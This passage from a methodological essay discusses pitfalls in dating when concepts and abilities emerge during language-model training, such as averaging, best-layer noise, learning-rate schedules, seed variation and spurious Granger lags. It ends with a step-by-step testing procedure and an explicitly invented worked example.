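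In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so a threshold in the metric can't explain the split.

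Baherwani and colleagues found jumps within training runs. In Pythia, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. However, later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change spread over two billion tokens could look like a jump. Steady change can also look sudden because the model computes probabilities non-linearly from scores called logits. If the difference between the correct token's logit and those of its rivals rises steadily from −5 to 5, its probability goes from 12% to 88% in the middle 40% of that time.

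They also copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, which recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that changes in attention produced the improvement, though they had chosen the heads for their effect on the same prompt. It doesn't show that the change was sudden, because the patch would also work if the attention patterns had changed gradually.

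The most useful precaution when dating a concept is to plot a continuous score for individual examples next to the accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Looking for such measures can mislead, however. If a researcher tries 20 that have nothing to do with the ability, and each is equally likely to change before or after the jump, about ten will look like precursors.

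### Averages that no word or layer followed

Averaging can make sudden changes look gradual, the opposite of a threshold's effect. If each of 100 bird names becomes decodable at a single step, and these steps are spread evenly from 1,000 to 10,000, average accuracy rises in a straight line. Baherwani and colleagues saw this in real models, where performance on different examples of the same task jumped at different times. They also trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each from a different small set of input bits. The loss on a single output dropped abruptly when attention heads began attending to the right inputs, but the total loss combined all 16 drops.

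Averaging dates can also reverse an order. Suppose a study dates two changes in three layers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Mean | Mean on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept decodable | 1K | 3K | 40K | 14.7K | 4.9K |
| Direction turns | 2K | 4K | 8K | 4.7K | 4.0K |

The concept came first in two of the three layers, but both averages put it second.

Averaging across layers can also give a date at which no layer was changing fastest. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Wang and colleagues found that the decodability of token frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The unweighted log-scale average for those 13 layers is about step 250, which is in neither range. Wang and colleagues plot the spread alongside their weighted average, so readers can see the two clusters.

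The remedy is to date both changes separately for each word, layer and run, subtract one date from the other, and report how the differences are distributed.

### The best layer of a flat profile

Choosing the best layer at each checkpoint can make a concept appear to migrate between layers because of noise alone. Suppose a concept is equally easy to read at all 32 layers of a model, and each layer's score has some independent random error. The best layer is then a random number from 1 to 32, and it will move by almost 11 layers on average between two checkpoints.

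The best layer's score is also too high, because the researcher has picked the highest of 32 noisy scores. With an error of 0.02 per layer, it will be about 0.04 above that layer's true score. If the errors get smaller during training, the best score will fall, and a researcher might wrongly report that the concept had weakened.

Neighbouring layers in a real transformer share most of their residual stream, so their errors aren't independent and the numbers will differ. A steady drift over many checkpoints is much stronger evidence of migration than a single comparison of the first and last, because five random draws come out in strictly falling order less than once in 120 tries.

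Besides reporting the score at every layer, a researcher can choose the best layer using half the words and score it on the other half. Resampling the words many times also gives a range for the best layer. If that range covers most of the network, the results are not good evidence of migration.

### Schedules and data order

Two measures can also change together because both follow the training schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, typically rises during a short warm-up and then falls. In a common schedule, it falls to zero along a cosine curve and is about 2% of its peak when training is 90% complete. The weights hardly move by then, so almost any direction inside the model will look stable.

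The clearest example is in *PolyPythias* (2025), where van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained the smaller Pythia models with new random seeds. They fitted probes for seven linguistic tasks and measured the angle between each probe's subspace at one checkpoint and the next. The angles rose early in training, levelled off, and shrank to about 20 degrees by the end. They note that this roughly follows the learning rate. If a concept seems to form early and its direction seems to settle late, that pattern could therefore reflect the learning rate schedule.

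Comparing every checkpoint with the final one makes this worse. The final checkpoint has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the curve has to end at 1 even if the direction was changing at random.

Events dated to step 1,000 in Pythia are also suspect, because that step comes just after a gap in the checkpoints and falls within the learning-rate warm-up. Researchers have placed the start of word-sense disambiguation and the first appearance of many crosscoder features there, and van der Wal and colleagues found that models began to give non-random answers at about the same point. Baherwani and colleagues, who followed the Pythia recipe, used 1,430 warm-up steps, so the learning rate at step 1,000 would be about 70% of its peak. The early collapse in RankMe also overlaps with the warm-up.

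New random seeds don't solve this problem, because every PolyPythias run of a given size uses the same schedule. Agreement with other model families is better evidence. Van der Wal and colleagues note that encoder models go through phases similar to Pythia's, and that Olsson and colleagues found induction heads forming at about 2.5 billion tokens, close to step 1,000 in Pythia. Still, different developers often choose similar schedules.

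*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, are converging evidence for a real reorganisation. The simultaneous jumps make a metric artifact less likely, but they could all have a single cause, such as the schedule, in which case they count as only one piece of evidence.

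The order of the training data can have the same effect. Because the original Pythia models share one data order, an unusual batch at step 5,000 could move several measures at that step in models of every size. PolyPythias does help here. Its seeds change the contents of the batches as well as the initial weights, so a change that recurs at the same step in all ten runs isn't due to one batch.

To test for a schedule effect, a researcher can continue training from two copies of a mid-run checkpoint and lower the learning rate in only one. If the concept's direction settles in that copy but keeps turning in the other, the lower learning rate caused it to settle. A run at a constant learning rate gives similar information, and the neurons in Wilam's code model were still changing in such a run.

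### How much do training runs differ?

Most reported orders are each based on a single run of one model. PolyPythias gives the best idea of how much the timing can vary between runs, because it covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probe scores followed much the same course across seeds, improving from about step 1,000 and mostly levelling off by step 10,000.

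Van der Wal and colleagues also used a hidden Markov model to divide each run into stages. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states based on summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. The table gives the mean step of each transition and the spread between seeds, in thousands of steps.

| Size | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
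| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The spread of zero for the 160-million-parameter model means only that the transition fell in the same 1,000-step interval for every seed. The spreads for the 410-million-parameter model are large even after excluding two seeds whose loss spiked during training. Studies of concepts often use this model, usually with a single training run. These transitions concern the weights in general, so a particular concept may form at a more consistent step across seeds, but this would need to be checked.

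The third and fourth transitions come at similar steps in all three model sizes. This would make sense if they mostly reflected the decline in the learning rate, which is fastest near the middle of the run, at about step 71,500.

For some abilities, the differences between seeds are larger still. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability appeared at different steps in different seeds, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired abilities more reliably and, on average, earlier. In the 16-bit task, the order in which the transformer learned the outputs changed from seed to seed, so a single run would show a clear order that was specific to its seed.

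Training runs with different seeds may also differ less in their early changes than in their late ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. After an initial period when all predictions were close to uniform, the models rapidly became more alike, then rapidly less alike, and then slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed the last stage. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern in four seeds of a small model. The sensitivity curves for different kinds of token had similar shapes across seeds, but differed most between seeds after the curves began to fan out. If these findings apply to concepts, early formation may replicate better than later reorganisation.

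Repeating a measurement on the same training run can change the step at which a concept appears to form. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, the estimate for moral meaning in context ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random seeds. The estimate for grammatical word order falls within that range, so the data don't establish which came first.

The evidence for an order depends on how much the gap between two changes varies across runs, not on how much the date of each change varies. If both dates have a standard deviation of 20,000 steps and vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of about 28,000 steps. If the dates have a correlation of 0.9, because a slow run delays both changes, the gap's standard deviation is only about 9,000 steps. Subtracting one date from the other within each run accounts for this correlation.

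Repeating the training run a few times can rule out chance as the explanation for the order. If both orders were equally likely, the concept would form first in all ten of ten runs only about once in 1,000 tries. Seeing the same order for twelve concepts in one run is much weaker evidence, because the concepts share the same initial weights, data and training schedule.

Dates from different model families also need care. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the number of training steps before induction heads appear with the formula

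$$U = e^{\alpha} B^{\beta} C^{\gamma}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ is the context length and the other symbols are fitted constants. This is another reason not to compare step numbers between suites. The study repeated six of its settings with two additional seeds to estimate the uncertainty.

### When one curve seems to predict another

A natural way to compare two curves is to shift one of them until they match best, and call the shift a lag. The Granger test is more formal. It asks whether past values of $X$ help to predict $Y$ once the past of $Y$ is known. In its simplest form, one fits

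$$Y_t = a + bY_{t-1} + cX_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

and tests whether $c$ differs from zero. Both methods are unreliable for training curves, because nearly everything in a model trends in one direction.

Take $X_t = t$ and $Y_t = t^2$, where $t$ is the number of the checkpoint. Neither depends on the other. But

$$t^2 = (t-1)^2 + 2(t-1) + 1$$

so $Y_t = Y_{t-1} + 2X_{t-1} + 1$ exactly. The previous value of $X$ turns an imperfect prediction of $Y$ into a perfect one. In the other direction, $X_t = X_{t-1} + 1$, so $Y$ adds nothing. With a little measurement noise, the test would report that $X$ leads $Y$ and not the reverse. Adding a second past value of $Y$ removes the effect, because $Y_t = 2Y_{t-1} - Y_{t-2} + 2$, so the result depends on how many past values the researcher includes.

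Simple correlations are no safer, because two quantities that both rise during training can correlate strongly even when their curves have different shapes. For example, $t$ and $t^2$ have a correlation of 0.97 over 20 checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the probe curves of different model sizes and conclude that small models indicate how larger ones will behave. They may be right, but curves that mostly rise and level off would correlate strongly anyway.

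Analysing the changes between checkpoints instead of the values removes some of the trend. But a shared schedule can still make the changes correlate, and unevenly spaced checkpoints violate the standard test's assumption of equal intervals.

Training runs with different seeds allow a better comparison. Because all the runs share the same schedule, a researcher can check whether *bird* sharpens unusually late in the runs where it forms unusually late. The researcher would first subtract the date of an unrelated concept to correct for runs that are slow in every respect. Any remaining correlation would be worth following up with an intervention.

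### A procedure for testing an order

The remedies fit together into one procedure.

1. Name both tests before looking at the curves, including the layer, the event rule and the way of selecting features. Four rules for each of two measures and three ways of choosing a layer already allow 48 comparisons, and selecting features for stable firing makes firing look settled early.
2. Put both measures on comparable scales, for example by converting probe accuracy into the separation it implies.
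3. Report each date as an interval between checkpoints, and the gap as a range.
4. Repeat the comparison with other event rules.
5. Run the same analysis on an untrained model and on a control concept, such as a random group of nouns.
6. Simulate a single process, such as two clouds of points moving steadily apart, and see how often the observed gap appears.
7. Repeat the study over several seeds and compare the dates within each run.
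8. Intervene, first on the schedule and then on the concept or its geometry.

The last step is the most demanding, but a causal claim requires it. Biderman and colleagues likewise treat predicting an outcome from early training signals as a weaker form of understanding than being able to intervene when training goes wrong.

Suppose a researcher applies this to the claim that *bird* becomes decodable before the representations of birds and fish move apart, using ten seeds and 500 test nouns. These invented numbers come from one run, but the other runs are similar.

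| Step | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 60% | 84% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Separation implied by accuracy | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | no estimate |
| Measured separation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

By the halfway rule, accuracy changed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and separation changed between steps 4,000 and 8,000, so the gap is between 2,000 and 7,000 steps. The order is the same in all ten seeds. But the implied and measured separations match until accuracy reaches its ceiling, and the one-process simulation produces the same gap nearly every time. The claim fails despite the consistency across seeds, because a single process would produce this order in every run.

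The researcher had also planned to track the bird direction after aligning the checkpoints on other words. Between steps 8,000 and 16,000, the direction turns by 40 degrees in nine of the ten runs. Control concepts turn by at most 15 degrees in the same interval, and two probes fitted to different nouns at one checkpoint differ by 12 degrees. The turn had to come after decodability, since a direction means little before a probe works. The evidence is therefore the turn's size and its specificity to *bird*, not its timing.

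In three more runs with a longer warm-up, the probe succeeds later, between steps 2,000 and 4,000, but the turn still happens between steps 8,000 and 16,000. The warm-up therefore doesn't determine the timing of both changes. The researcher could test whether the turn matters by adding a penalty that holds the direction in place from step 8,000 and checking whether the model then predicts text about birds less accurately.
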